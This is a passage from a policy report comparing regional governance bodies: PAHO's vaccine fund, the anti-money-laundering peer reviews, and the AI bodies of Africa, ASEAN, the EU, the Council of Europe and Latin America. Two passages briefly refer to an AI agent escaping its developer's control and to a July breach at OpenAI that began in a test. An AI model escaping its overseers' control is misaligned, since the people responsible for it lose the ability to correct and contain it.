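PAHO's members set up its Revolving Fund in 1977 to buy vaccines and supplies. Countries estimate what they need for the coming year, and PAHO combines the orders and negotiates with manufacturers. It pays the supplier from a common pool of capital, and the country repays the pool after delivery, normally within 60 days. Every participant pays the same price for the same product, so a small country such as Barbados gets the price negotiated for the combined order.

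The Fund's pooled purchasing helped countries keep up regular vaccination, and in 1994 the Americas became the first WHO region certified free of polio. Mass campaigns and disease surveillance also contributed greatly to that result.

Regional and global interests sometimes conflicted. PAHO required suppliers to give the Fund their lowest price anywhere in the world. Some manufacturers objected because they wanted to charge the poorest countries less through Gavi, the global vaccine partnership, without having to give middle-income Latin American countries the same discount. PAHO made exceptions for some newer vaccines.

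The Fund also had little power when vaccines were scarce. During the COVID-19 pandemic it bought doses for the region under the global COVAX scheme, but richer countries had already signed contracts for much of the early supply. Pooling orders gets small buyers a better price in an ordinary year, but it does not get them doses ahead of larger buyers who can pay in advance.

### Reporting an outbreak

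Countries report outbreaks under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement that took its present form in 2005 and came into force in 2007. Every country has an office that must be reachable at all times. The office has 48 hours to assess a worrying event and, if it could become an international emergency, another 24 hours to notify the WHO. In the Americas, the office sends the report to PAHO, whose staff act as the WHO's regional contact point.

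PAHO staff also follow news reports and other unofficial sources, and can ask a country to verify what they find without waiting for its government to report it. The country should give a first answer within 24 hours. Only the WHO's Director-General can declare an international emergency, after hearing from a committee of experts.

In April 2009 PAHO's staff asked Mexico about reports of an unusual respiratory illness in the state of Veracruz, and Mexico confirmed an outbreak. Later that month, laboratories in the United States and Canada identified a new influenza virus in samples, and the WHO declared an emergency on 25 April, a fast response for a system less than two years old.

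Mexico suffered for its openness, however. Argentina and Cuba were among the countries that suspended flights from Mexico, although the WHO had advised against travel restrictions. Neither PAHO nor the WHO could make them resume flights. A government that remembers this may hesitate to report the next outbreak, and the same problem could arise in any system that relies on countries to report their own incidents.

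### GAFILAT and CFATF review their neighbours

The anti-money-laundering groups are not based on a treaty. The Caribbean Financial Action Task Force (CFATF) grew out of a 1990 meeting in Aruba, and its members set out their commitments in a memorandum of understanding in 1996. Nine South American governments signed a similar memorandum in Cartagena, Colombia, in December 2000. Their group later admitted Mexico, Cuba and several Central American countries, and it took the name Financial Action Task Force of Latin America (GAFILAT) in 2014.

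Members of both groups promise to follow FATF's 40 Recommendations, which cover subjects such as how banks identify customers and how police trace criminal money. They check one another through mutual evaluations:

1. The country under review sends its laws, statistics and examples of cases.
2. Officials from other member countries, usually lawyers, financial supervisors and police, compare the laws with FATF's recommendations.
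3. The team spends about two weeks in the country, interviewing officials and banks to find out whether the laws work.
4. The country and outside reviewers comment on a draft, and the regional group's members debate it and adopt a final report.

Members fund the small secretariats, with some help from donors. Governments also lend the assessors and keep paying their salaries. For a Caribbean state with a handful of specialists, losing one for several weeks is a real burden, but that person returns knowing how a strict review works.

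Officials who review a neighbouring country have a reason to be lenient, because that country's officials may later review theirs. FATF tries to limit this leniency by using the same method everywhere and letting outside reviewers challenge drafts whose scores look too generous.

### The grey list

The regional group scores a country's performance, and FATF decides how to respond. If the scores are poor enough, FATF's review group examines the country, which normally has about a year to improve. FATF can then add it to its public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. The country agrees to a plan with deadlines and leaves the list once FATF has confirmed on a visit that the reforms are in place.

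Banks and investors react when FATF grey-lists a country, even though FATF does not ask its members to punish listed countries. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. This average may be a poor guide to any one country, because listed countries often have other problems that put investors off.

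The pressure can produce reforms. While Jamaica was on the grey list, from February 2020 to June 2024, it brought more businesses under supervision and improved its information on who really owns companies. Barbados and Panama also completed their plans and left the list. But four years is a long time for a small economy to be on it.

### Rules that small states did not write

Caribbean governments have complained for decades that they have to follow standards set by others. In 2000 FATF published its first list of "non-cooperative" countries and territories. Six of the 15 were in Latin America and the Caribbean: the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Dominica, Panama, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. None of the 15 was a FATF member, although a good deal of the world's dirty money passed through banks in member countries.

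Argentina, Brazil and Mexico are still the region's only full members of FATF. GAFILAT and CFATF are associate members, so their delegates can attend meetings and comment on draft standards, but the full members make the decisions. A CFATF member such as Dominica can vote on a report assessing its neighbour, but not on the FATF rules used in the assessment.

FATF has responded to some of this. Elisa de Anda Madrazo of Mexico became its president in July 2024, and FATF began inviting individual members of the regional groups to its meetings as guests, with the Cayman Islands among the first. In October 2024 it changed its grey-list criteria to focus on its members, high-income countries and larger financial centres, and gave the least developed countries more time. These changes make the listing fairer but do not give small states a share in writing the standards.

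### Three kinds of link

ABACC is a *joint inspector*, which does the same checks as the global body and shares the evidence. PAHO is a *regional office*, which carries out a global organisation's work but has its own members and funding. GAFILAT and CFATF are *peer reviewers*, whose members assess one another against a global standard.

| | Joint inspector | Regional office | Peer reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
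| Founding instrument | 1991 treaty, then a four-party agreement with the IAEA | 1924 code and 1947 constitution, then a 1949 agreement with the WHO | Memoranda of understanding |
| What the global body receives | Material accounts and inspection reports | Outbreak reports, plans and budgets | Evaluation reports with scores |
| Final judgement | IAEA Board of Governors | WHO Director-General, for emergencies | FATF, for the grey list |
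| Who pays | Each party pays its own costs | Members, through both organisations | Members, who also lend assessors |
| Main weakness | Cannot give assurance about undeclared sites | Depends on one large contributor | Most members do not write the standard |

In all three fields, the global body makes the decision with the most serious consequences. Regional bodies influence it earlier, when they collect the evidence, choose the staff or write the first assessment. PAHO has the most freedom, largely because it existed before the WHO and could bargain over the terms of their relationship. ABACC also had a working system in place when it negotiated with the IAEA. The regional anti-money-laundering groups adopted a standard that FATF had already written, and had much less to bargain with.

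Marzo lists five conditions for a successful regional safeguards system: a robust legal framework, independence from governments, technical ability, procedures compatible with the IAEA's, and lasting political and financial support. ABACC meets most of them. Its history suggests a sixth condition, that members have nuclear programmes of similar importance and want to know what the others are doing, as Argentina and Brazil did. Mutual inspection would make little sense between a country with 25 nuclear facilities and one with none.

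A regional office needs to provide a service that its members would miss. Governments that disagree about almost everything else still buy vaccines through PAHO, which gives them a reason to keep funding its less visible work, such as following up rumours of an outbreak. A regional office also needs income from more than one source, as the 2020 crisis showed.

Peer review needs the least law and money to start, but it relies on someone outside the region to impose consequences for a bad report. It also assumes that the country can fix what the reviewers find. Jamaica had a functioning parliament, regulators and courts, and could pass the laws on its list. Haiti went on the grey list in June 2021, a few weeks before its president was assassinated. It was still there four years later, when armed gangs controlled most of the capital.

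## Regional AI bodies in Africa, Southeast Asia and Europe

On nuclear safeguards, health and money laundering, regional bodies work with a global organisation that makes the most serious decisions. Regional AI bodies have no such partner, because the UN Panel only assesses research and the Global Dialogue only hosts discussion. They also differ widely in their powers and stage of development. The European Union's AI Office can fine a developer, while the Africa AI Council can only give advice. Southeast Asia's AI safety network had still not formally launched as of July 2026.

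### Africa's strategy and council

The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy guides governments but does not bind them. In April 2025, African leaders meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, aligned a further declaration with it (reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). About 17 African countries had adopted national AI strategies by April 2026, based on the list in the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*.

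The Africa AI Council belongs to Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, companies and development partners. The AU helped to choose the Council's members but did not create it. Smart Africa's steering committee approved the idea in Kigali, according to CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council*. In February 2025, TechAfrica News reported that the organisers would present the 15 members at a summit in Rwanda, but Smart Africa's board did not formally establish the Council until November. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda chairs the board, which has 42 heads of state.

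More than 400 people applied for the 15 seats on the Africa AI Council, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). Smart Africa, the AU Commission and the ITU ran the selection. Seven members are ministers in charge of digital technology, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight include executives from Google, Microsoft and the telecoms company Orange, the Gates Foundation's Africa director, and the data scientist Vukosi Marivate.

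Google and Microsoft therefore help advise African governments on rules that both companies would have to follow. This is tolerable while the Council only makes recommendations, but would be a serious problem if governments gave the Council regulatory powers.

The Africa AI Council held its first meeting on 24 January 2026, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Zerrouki appointed member of Africa AI Council* (2026). Its members first met in person around the start of March, at a mobile industry fair in Barcelona. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reports progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships, but no specific decision.

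The Council now has working groups on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. On 1 December Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an "AI Leaders Collective" to support these groups (Africapreneurs, *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective*, 2026). Officials, researchers and companies will work for short periods, each devoted to one question from a working group. The organisers have not given dates or explained how they will choose participants. A year after its founding, the Council seems to have organised itself but produced little policy.

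None of the six groups deals specifically with safety. Before the Council started work, Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* urged it to take on this neglected subject by training researchers, gathering evidence of local harms and building ways to test models. The governance group could still do some of this. For now, Africa's link to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is Kenya, which joined as a country.

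Africa's more formal route to the UN does not go through the Council. The UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA) held a regional consultation on AI governance, which a senior AU Commission official helped to close. UNECA lists an Addis Ababa Declaration as one of the results and includes draft themes for the Global Dialogue in its list of working documents. African governments could therefore prepare a shared position before the Geneva meeting.

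### ASEAN's guide and safety network

In 2024, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide on AI governance and ethics for organisations that develop or use AI. In 2025, it added advice on generative AI and a roadmap that runs to 2030.

On 26 October 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on establishing an AI safety network called ASEAN AI Safe. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes it as voluntary. Ten countries are due to carry it out, from Singapore, which has its own AI safety institute, to Laos and Myanmar. Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN the same day, is not one of them.

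According to the US-ASEAN Business Council, Malaysia would present detailed arrangements for the network to ASEAN's digital ministers in January 2026 and host its headquarters soon afterwards. A secretariat would run the network under a governing council of senior officials from the member states. The network would share good practice, train officials, support research and work with outside governments and companies.

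After the ministers met in Hanoi, The Star reported that the ASEAN AI Safety Network would have its secretariat in Kuala Lumpur (*Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao Kim Hourn, was already proposing that Japan work with the network on deploying AI safely.

Six months later, in July 2026, the network still did not formally exist. In ASEAN's *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026), the Secretary-General called it the world's first regionally endorsed AI safety network and promised that ASEAN would establish it "within this year". The network has a declaration, ten participating states and a host city, but no known output. It is unclear whether ASEAN has established it since, how many people will work there or who will pay them.

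### The EU's AI Office and AI Board

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Office alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explained. These rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most advanced AI models have had to notify the European Commission about those models, and assess and reduce their risks. For the first year, the AI Office could only discuss problems with the developers. The Commission says it used that time for technical talks, and that most of the relevant companies signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply.

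Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it and order the developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict the sale of a model or recall it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These are roughly the powers that OpenAI's leaders wanted in 2023 for an international authority, but they apply only to the EU market.

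The AI Office has a small staff for this job. A Commission official said in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office had 145 people in six teams. An outside expert estimated that about 35 people worked on enforcement and wanted them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission has been hiring, but it competes for specialists with the companies it regulates.

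National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's other rules, such as those for AI that screens job applicants. The AI Board, which has one representative from each of the 27 member states, advises the Commission and helps these authorities apply the law consistently, but it cannot impose fines. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which are some of the Act's strictest, until 2 December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

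The AI Office takes part in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, where its staff can compare testing methods with other governments. Unlike most of those institutes, it can both test a model and punish the developer. It has been able to do so for only four months, so it is too early to know how firmly it will act.

### A treaty that countries outside Europe can join

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026.

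| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Council of Europe members (15) | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Other states (5) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |
| Regional organisation (1) | European Union |

A government that ratifies the convention must make sure public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, if an AI system could significantly affect people's rights, they must be able to get enough information to contest decisions that relied heavily on it. Governments can apply the same obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU will rely on the AI Act.

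The convention does not cover defence, and governments need not apply it when protecting national security. It also leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. It is therefore doubtful whether the convention would cover an incident like OpenAI's July breach, which began in a test.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). By late October only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, and none of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three ratifications would have to come from the 15 members in the table unless others sign. If the fifth ratification comes in December 2026, the convention will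 take effect on 1 April 2027.

The United States signed under President Biden. Given President Trump's opposition to international control of AI, it is unlikely to ratify soon.

Uruguay became the first Latin American country to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention on 2 September 2025 (Council of Europe, 2025), and is still the only one. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru can sign at any time because they also took part in the negotiations. The region's other 28 states, including Brazil, Chile and the whole Caribbean, can join only once the convention is in force, and they will need an invitation that every existing party agrees to.

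Once the convention takes effect, a Conference of the Parties will monitor it. Each government must report within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must set up independent oversight at home. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes, but it cannot send inspectors or impose fines.

Uruguay would sit in the Conference as an equal, though it would have to contribute to the costs. It would not sit on the Committee of Ministers, where Council of Europe members approve amendments. But an amendment takes effect only if every party accepts it, so Uruguay could block one. That would put it in a better position than small Caribbean states are in under the anti-money-laundering rules.

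### How the four compare

| | Legal force | Staff and money | Tie to the UN or safety institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Council | Advice only | 15 members, with support from Smart Africa; budget unclear | ITU helped select the members |
| ASEAN AI Safe | Voluntary | Secretariat planned in Kuala Lumpur; budget unclear | Outside partnerships planned |
| EU AI Office | Can investigate, order changes and fine | 145 staff, paid by the EU | Takes part in the network of institutes |
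| Council of Europe convention | Binding on parties once in force | Council of Europe staff; parties from outside the organisation contribute | No formal tie |

The AU, ASEAN, the EU and the Council of Europe all have observer status at the UN General Assembly, which Argentina and Brazil failed to get for their nuclear agency. Observers can speak, but only states can vote. None of the four organisations has a reserved place on the UN Panel.

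### What gives a regional body influence

The EU has the strongest claim to influence over AI developers because it combines a rich market with a binding law. American companies signed its code of practice because they want to sell in Europe and could be fined there. Neither the market nor the law would have been enough alone. ASEAN's countries have more people than the EU, but their AI guide is voluntary, so developers have little reason to change their models. The comparison is imperfect because Europeans also spend far more on technology, so even a strict ASEAN law might have less effect than the EU's.

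Regulators can use market access as leverage only over companies that are able and willing to sell in their market. When the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June, European regulators could not restore it. It is also unclear how far the AI Act changes what developers do outside Europe. A company might make one safer model for everyone, or it might do the extra paperwork only for the EU.

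A treaty can give small countries some of the legal weight they lack individually, but only if enough of them ratify it. Two years after opening for signature, the Council of Europe's AI convention had one ratification. The EU could join without writing a new law for companies because it had already passed the AI Act, but Uruguay and others may need longer.

Pooling expertise could take fewer resources than other ways of gaining influence. A regional team could, for example, test how safely AI models answer in Khmer or Hausa, which a laboratory in California might not do. Foreign regulators and the UN Panel could then use the results. The idea is promising but almost untested, since ASEAN's network has barely begun and Africa's Council has no group devoted to safety.

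The case for a common vote is also hard to assess. Tombe (2026) argued in *Priorities for Africa* that Africa is more exposed to AI's harms but has limited influence, and called for stronger regional responses alongside global governance. Africa has 54 votes in the General Assembly, more than a quarter of the total. Yet the Assembly adopted its main AI resolutions without a vote, and neither Africa nor Latin America voted as a bloc in the recorded vote on the UN Panel's members. The list of members would have passed without any African support. A bloc could matter more in the 2027 review of the UN's two AI bodies.

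## How Latin American and Caribbean governments cooperate on AI

Latin American and Caribbean governments agreed in 2023 to work towards a regional AI council, but they have not created one. Instead, they have the LAC Working Group on AI ethics, which prepares work plans for ministers to approve. The group has no founding treaty and no power over governments or companies. A UN commission, two development banks and several regional blocs also work on AI, and some of them have more staff and money than the group.

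### From a letter of intent to a working group

The idea of a council came from CAF, a development bank whose shareholders are mainly governments in the region, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. In May 2022 they signed a letter of intent and pledged to create a Regional AI Ethics Council, according to CAF (2022), though they could not create it alone. The council would help governments apply the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which UNESCO's member states had adopted a few months earlier. Its members would include national and local governments, and it would develop methods, guidelines and training.

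The letter did not require any state to join. Governments took up the idea themselves about 17 months later, at a ministerial summit in Santiago, Chile, on 23 and 24 October 2023. La Región Hoy reported that 18 countries attended. In the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), the governments approved a working group "with a view to" setting up an intergovernmental AI council. They asked Chile to lead the group and call a meeting in the first half of 2024, and each country promised to name a contact official.

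The ministers wrote that they wanted to work together because developing countries had been absent or poorly represented when governments and companies made decisions about technology. They also thought the region could benefit from coordinating its positions and sharing computing power.

### Cartagena and Montevideo

Colombia hosted the next ministerial meeting, which was not part of the UNESCO series, in Cartagena in August 2024. In the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), 17 governments promised to promote dialogue to agree on coordinated positions in international forums on AI. They wanted countries from the region to help design any international framework, and wanted that framework to address gaps in access, talent, data, infrastructure and regulatory capacity.

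Cuba signed with a reservation. It objected to a paragraph thanking several organisations for their support, because some of them did not represent every country in the region. The list included the Organization of American States (OAS) and the Inter-American Development Bank, and Cuba does not take part in either. A similar problem could arise in choosing a host for a future council, because an organisation that suits most governments may exclude a few.

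The second summit in the main series took place in Montevideo, Uruguay, on 3 and 4 October 2024. The *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024) gave the process most of its present structure. In it, ministers made the LAC Working Group permanent, told it to write its own terms of reference and passed the leadership from Chile to Uruguay. They also approved a first roadmap and decided to hold a summit every year.

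The next one took place more than 20 months later.

### Santo Domingo

Delegates from more than 20 countries met in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026. DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported that they approved a second roadmap, for 2026–2027, and that the Dominican Republic took over the LAC Working Group's presidency for the same period. According to the OECD's summary of the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), ministers saw the new roadmap as a move from planning to implementation. They again promised to meet every year.

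The roadmap has the same five headings as the first one: governance and regulation, talent and the future of work, vulnerable groups, the environment, and infrastructure. Governments gave themselves 12 months to carry it out. The planned results include a regional group of disinformation specialists, a guide to responding quickly to disinformation incidents, an online course on gender and AI, and a regional standard for data infrastructure. Governments also plan studies and workshops on infrastructure and on data sandboxes, which are controlled settings for trying out new uses of data.

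Federico Lecumberry, a machine learning professor in Uruguay, called regional agreements fundamental but noticed that the word "sovereignty" was missing, according to SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026). This looks like a change of tone, since ministers in Montevideo had described the roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's digital sovereignty. The word may have become harder to agree on, or the drafters may have preferred to write about practical work.

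### Still only a working group

The Regional Council promised in 2022 does not exist in law. Ministers left it as a goal in Santiago and did not mention it in Montevideo. The OECD's summary of the Santo Domingo agreement mentions only the LAC Working Group, which it describes as a permanent coordinating body.

The declaration itself is a better authority than some secondary sources, which give a different impression. CEDIA's database entry *Regional Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists the council among the commitments from Santiago and classifies the outcome as politically binding. It also names all 33 states of the region as "countries involved", though only 18 attended.

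The LAC Working Group's informal status probably matters little for writing guidelines and running courses, and the group already does much of what CAF and UNESCO had in mind for the council. But an informal group will find it hard to hire staff, hold money or sign an agreement with a global organisation in its own name. The nuclear agency of Argentina and Brazil could sign its four-party agreement with the IAEA because a treaty had made it a legal body. The region's two anti-money-laundering groups began with memoranda of understanding rather than treaties, and the LAC Working Group's members could sign something similar without waiting for their parliaments.

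### Members, decisions and money

The two earlier declarations and the first roadmap leave several basic questions open.

| Question | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Who belongs? | Governments in the region that take part and name a contact official; the declarations contain no fixed list |
| Who leads? | Chile (2023–2024), Uruguay (2024–2026), Dominican Republic (2026–2027) |
| Who decides? | Ministers approve declarations and roadmaps at summits; the Santiago and Montevideo declarations set no voting rule |
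| Who is the secretariat? | UNESCO and CAF |
| Who pays? | UNESCO and CAF offer technical and financial help; the Santiago and Montevideo declarations set no budget or membership fees |

In practice, governments seem to seek consensus. The 20 countries in Montevideo unanimously chose the Dominican Republic as the next host, according to Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024). Consensus is a reasonable rule for a group that produces guides and workshops, but it would work badly if the group had to criticise a member, because that member could block the criticism.

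Support from UNESCO and CAF has kept the process going through three presidencies, although governments in Santiago had considered asking for only two years of support. But this support also gives the two organisations influence over what the group does. Under the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024), members choose projects partly according to whether technical assistance is available. A government with an urgent problem that neither organisation can help with may therefore struggle to get it chosen as a project.

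The LAC Working Group could also lose some of its funding, because the United States, which has provided about 8% of UNESCO's budget, is due to leave the agency at the end of December 2026. The effect may be small, since CAF also contributes, but the Pan American Health Organization's crisis in 2020 showed the risk to a regional body of depending on money it does not control.

### What became of the first roadmap

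The first roadmap, for 2024–2025, listed 11 products, all but one due within 12 months. The LAC Working Group was supposed to track progress and report to the next summit. At that summit, in Santo Domingo, ministers praised the roadmap for helping to develop regional tools for governing AI. The OECD's summary does not name a finished product, so it is hard to tell what they were praising.

The second roadmap provides some clues. The table shows which of the 11 products have a related item among the results named for 2026–2027.

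| Planned for 2024–2025 | Related item in 2026–2027 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI rules and governance models | None named | Not documented |
| Method for drafting AI regulation | None named | Not documented |
| Coordination on AI and disinformation | Specialist group and response guide | Carried forward |
| Framework for AI literacy | None named | Not documented |
| Workshops for government leaders | None named | Not documented |
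| Exchange and guide on women and AI | Online course on gender and AI | Carried forward |
| Study of racism and AI in public security | None named | Not documented |
| Guide to AI for disasters and conservation | None named | Not documented |
| Study of AI's environmental risks | None named | Not documented |
| Study of demand for high-performance computing | Studies and workshops on infrastructure | Carried forward |
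| Recommendations on data for training algorithms | Data infrastructure standard and sandboxes | Carried forward |

Four subjects continue in some form. Governments may have finished the first stage of that work and moved on to the next, or they may be trying again. The other seven products may be complete, late or abandoned. Data governance was the only work not subject to the 12-month deadline, so its reappearance is unsurprising.

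If governments have dropped the study of racism in public security, that would be a loss. Police forces are among the public bodies whose AI systems can do the most harm to individuals, and a country may find it easier to join a regional study than to commission a critical one about its own police.

Gisselle Burbano, who leads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in the region, told SciDev.Net that she would judge the new roadmap by how many countries turned its commitments into policy, more than by the number of documents. That is a better test, but someone has to track which countries have done so. The LAC Working Group could start by publishing a one-page summary of each product's status. The second roadmap's 12 months end around June 2027, shortly after the next UN Global Dialogue.

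### The disinformation specialists

The specialist group is the most concrete new plan from Santo Domingo. In it, technical specialists, academics and representatives of international organisations will monitor disinformation, collect evidence and develop tools for a coordinated response. Burbano said frequent elections and heavy use of social networks leave the region increasingly exposed to disinformation.

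Luciana Benotti, an AI researcher at Argentina's National University of Córdoba, warned that there is no mathematical way to tell whether a generative model's output is true. If she is right, the specialists cannot rely on software to find false statements, but they could still usefully warn one another about particular campaigns. A fake recording of a candidate that circulates in one country may well turn up in another with a different name attached.

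A group that monitors disinformation for governments could also end up monitoring their critics, and governments in the region disagree a good deal about press freedom. The academics in the group offer some protection, but published rules on what information it may collect and who can see it would offer more.

Benotti also wanted regional coordination on the treatment of workers. She said AI was making it harder for graduates to find junior technology jobs and putting more pressure on experienced staff. Work is one of the roadmap's five headings, but none of the results named in the OECD's summary deals with it directly.

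The two roadmaps also contain little about frontier AI. None of the products listed in them involves testing the most capable models or reporting an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control. This is understandable because the process began with UNESCO's ethics recommendation, years before OpenAI's July breach. Governments would have to agree on a wider mandate before the LAC Working Group could contribute much to frontier safety.

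### ECLAC's parallel agenda

The LAC Working Group's closest competitor is the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC, or CEPAL in Spanish). ECLAC's digital agenda, eLAC, dates from 2005, and governments renew it every few years.

For a time, the two processes had similar working groups. CEPAL's *Grupo de trabajo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) describes a group for technical debate on AI policy, which was to run until ECLAC's ministerial conference later that year. Chilean and Uruguayan agencies coordinated it, with ECLAC as the secretariat. At the same time, Chile was helping to lead the other process's working group, which Uruguay soon took over. Governments had said in both Cartagena and Montevideo that they wanted to avoid duplicating work.

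On 2 December 2026, governments meeting in São Paulo adopted the latest agenda, eLAC2028, the first with AI in its title. 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026) reports that it contains 36 objectives, covering AI infrastructure and the economic and social changes that AI brings. Twenty-four countries approved it and Brazil took the chair, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026).

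ECLAC has some practical advantages over the LAC Working Group, including a permanent staff of economists and statisticians. Under the previous agenda, ECLAC described a follow-up mechanism with four levels of coordination, and in São Paulo it presented a report on how that agenda had gone. It also presented a study of high-performance computing in Latin America and the opportunities for cooperation, which is close to what the LAC Working Group had promised in its first roadmap. Unless the two bodies worked on it together, governments may have paid for the same research twice.

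UNESCO's process focuses more clearly on human rights and covers subjects, such as racism and disinformation, that an economic commission might neglect. The two processes could divide the work along those lines. For now they overlap heavily, and a small ministry has to send someone to both.

### Other organisations with a claim

The region's other organisations have different members, and none has an obvious right to lead on AI.

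| Body | Role | Members | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLAC | UN research and policy commission | All 33 states in the region, and others from outside | eLAC2028, a regional AI index, studies of computing and business use |
| OAS | Political forum for the Americas | Most states in the Americas, including the United States | A 2023 framework on data governance and AI |
| Inter-American Development Bank | Lends money and gives technical help | 48 countries, of which 26 in the region can borrow | fAIr LAC, a programme on responsible AI, and help with governance and data |
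| CARICOM | Caribbean integration | 15 full members | Limited; UNESCO led a Caribbean AI policy roadmap in 2021 |
| Mercosur | South American trade bloc | Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay; Venezuela is suspended | Mostly through its digital agenda |
| Central American Integration System (SICA) | Central American integration | Eight states, including Belize and the Dominican Republic | Mostly through its regional digital strategy |

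Development banks can provide funding, which makes them more useful than declarations to a ministry that wants to hire specialists or build a test laboratory. The Inter-American Development Bank (BID in Spanish), for example, has a technical cooperation project to help countries benefit from AI, partly by improving their governance and data.

Within Mercosur and SICA, members already negotiate common trade rules, so they could in principle agree on standards for AI products that cross their borders. But Mercosur has only five active members, so it can't represent the whole region, and Argentina and Brazil often disagree about how much governments should regulate.

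In April 2026 UNESCO launched an observatory on AI in education that includes the education ministries of all 33 countries in the region, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches regional observatory on AI in education* (2026). CAF, ECLAC and Chile's national AI centre (CENIA) are partners, and the UN Panel is represented on its advisory council. Schools are an easier subject for cooperation than frontier models or police surveillance, but the observatory may still be a useful example because it has a narrow task and asks ministries to share evidence rather than adopt a common political position.

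### Speaking with one voice

On 3 November, ministers from Latin America, Spain and Portugal launched an Ibero-American AI alliance in Madrid. The accompanying declaration sets out 13 priorities for AI, according to El Día's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). Ideological differences split the initiative. Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026) reports that Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from both the alliance and the declaration. A few weeks later, Marco Llinás, a division director at ECLAC, said he wanted Latin America to speak "with a single voice" in international forums on AI despite these differences.

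Both governments had signed the Cartagena declaration two years before, promising to seek coordinated positions. In February, Paraguay had also voted against the UN Panel's members, unlike several of its neighbours. Governments in the region are also choosing different partners. Uruguay has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, and several other Latin American countries have joined the US-led Pax Silica.

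A common position on strict regulation is therefore unlikely. Governments might agree more easily on Llinás's own priorities. He argued that the region need not compete in every part of the AI industry and could become strong in applications for sectors such as farming. The region's cheap, clean energy attracts data centres, but he wanted countries to do more than provide the land for them. He also wanted governments to have some control over the data and to buy technology from several suppliers. A government that dislikes regulation could support most of this, since it is largely about getting better terms for the region.

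### How much capacity the region has

The best regional measure is the Latin American AI Index, which CENIA and ECLAC produce. The 2026 edition covers 20 countries and combines scores for basic conditions such as infrastructure, for research and adoption, and for governance. The scores below, out of 100, come from Acento's *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran América Latina y Caribe en inteligencia artificial* (2026) and TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026).

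| Group | Countries |
|---|---|
| Above 60 | Chile (71.4), Brazil (68.4), Uruguay (67) |
| 35 to 60 | Colombia (56.8), Costa Rica (56), Argentina (55.6), Peru (52.7), Mexico (52), Ecuador (51.8), Dominican Republic (45.1), Panama (39.3), El Salvador (37.9), Trinidad and Tobago (35.5) |
| Below 35 | Bolivia, Cuba, Guatemala, Honduras, Jamaica, Paraguay, Venezuela |

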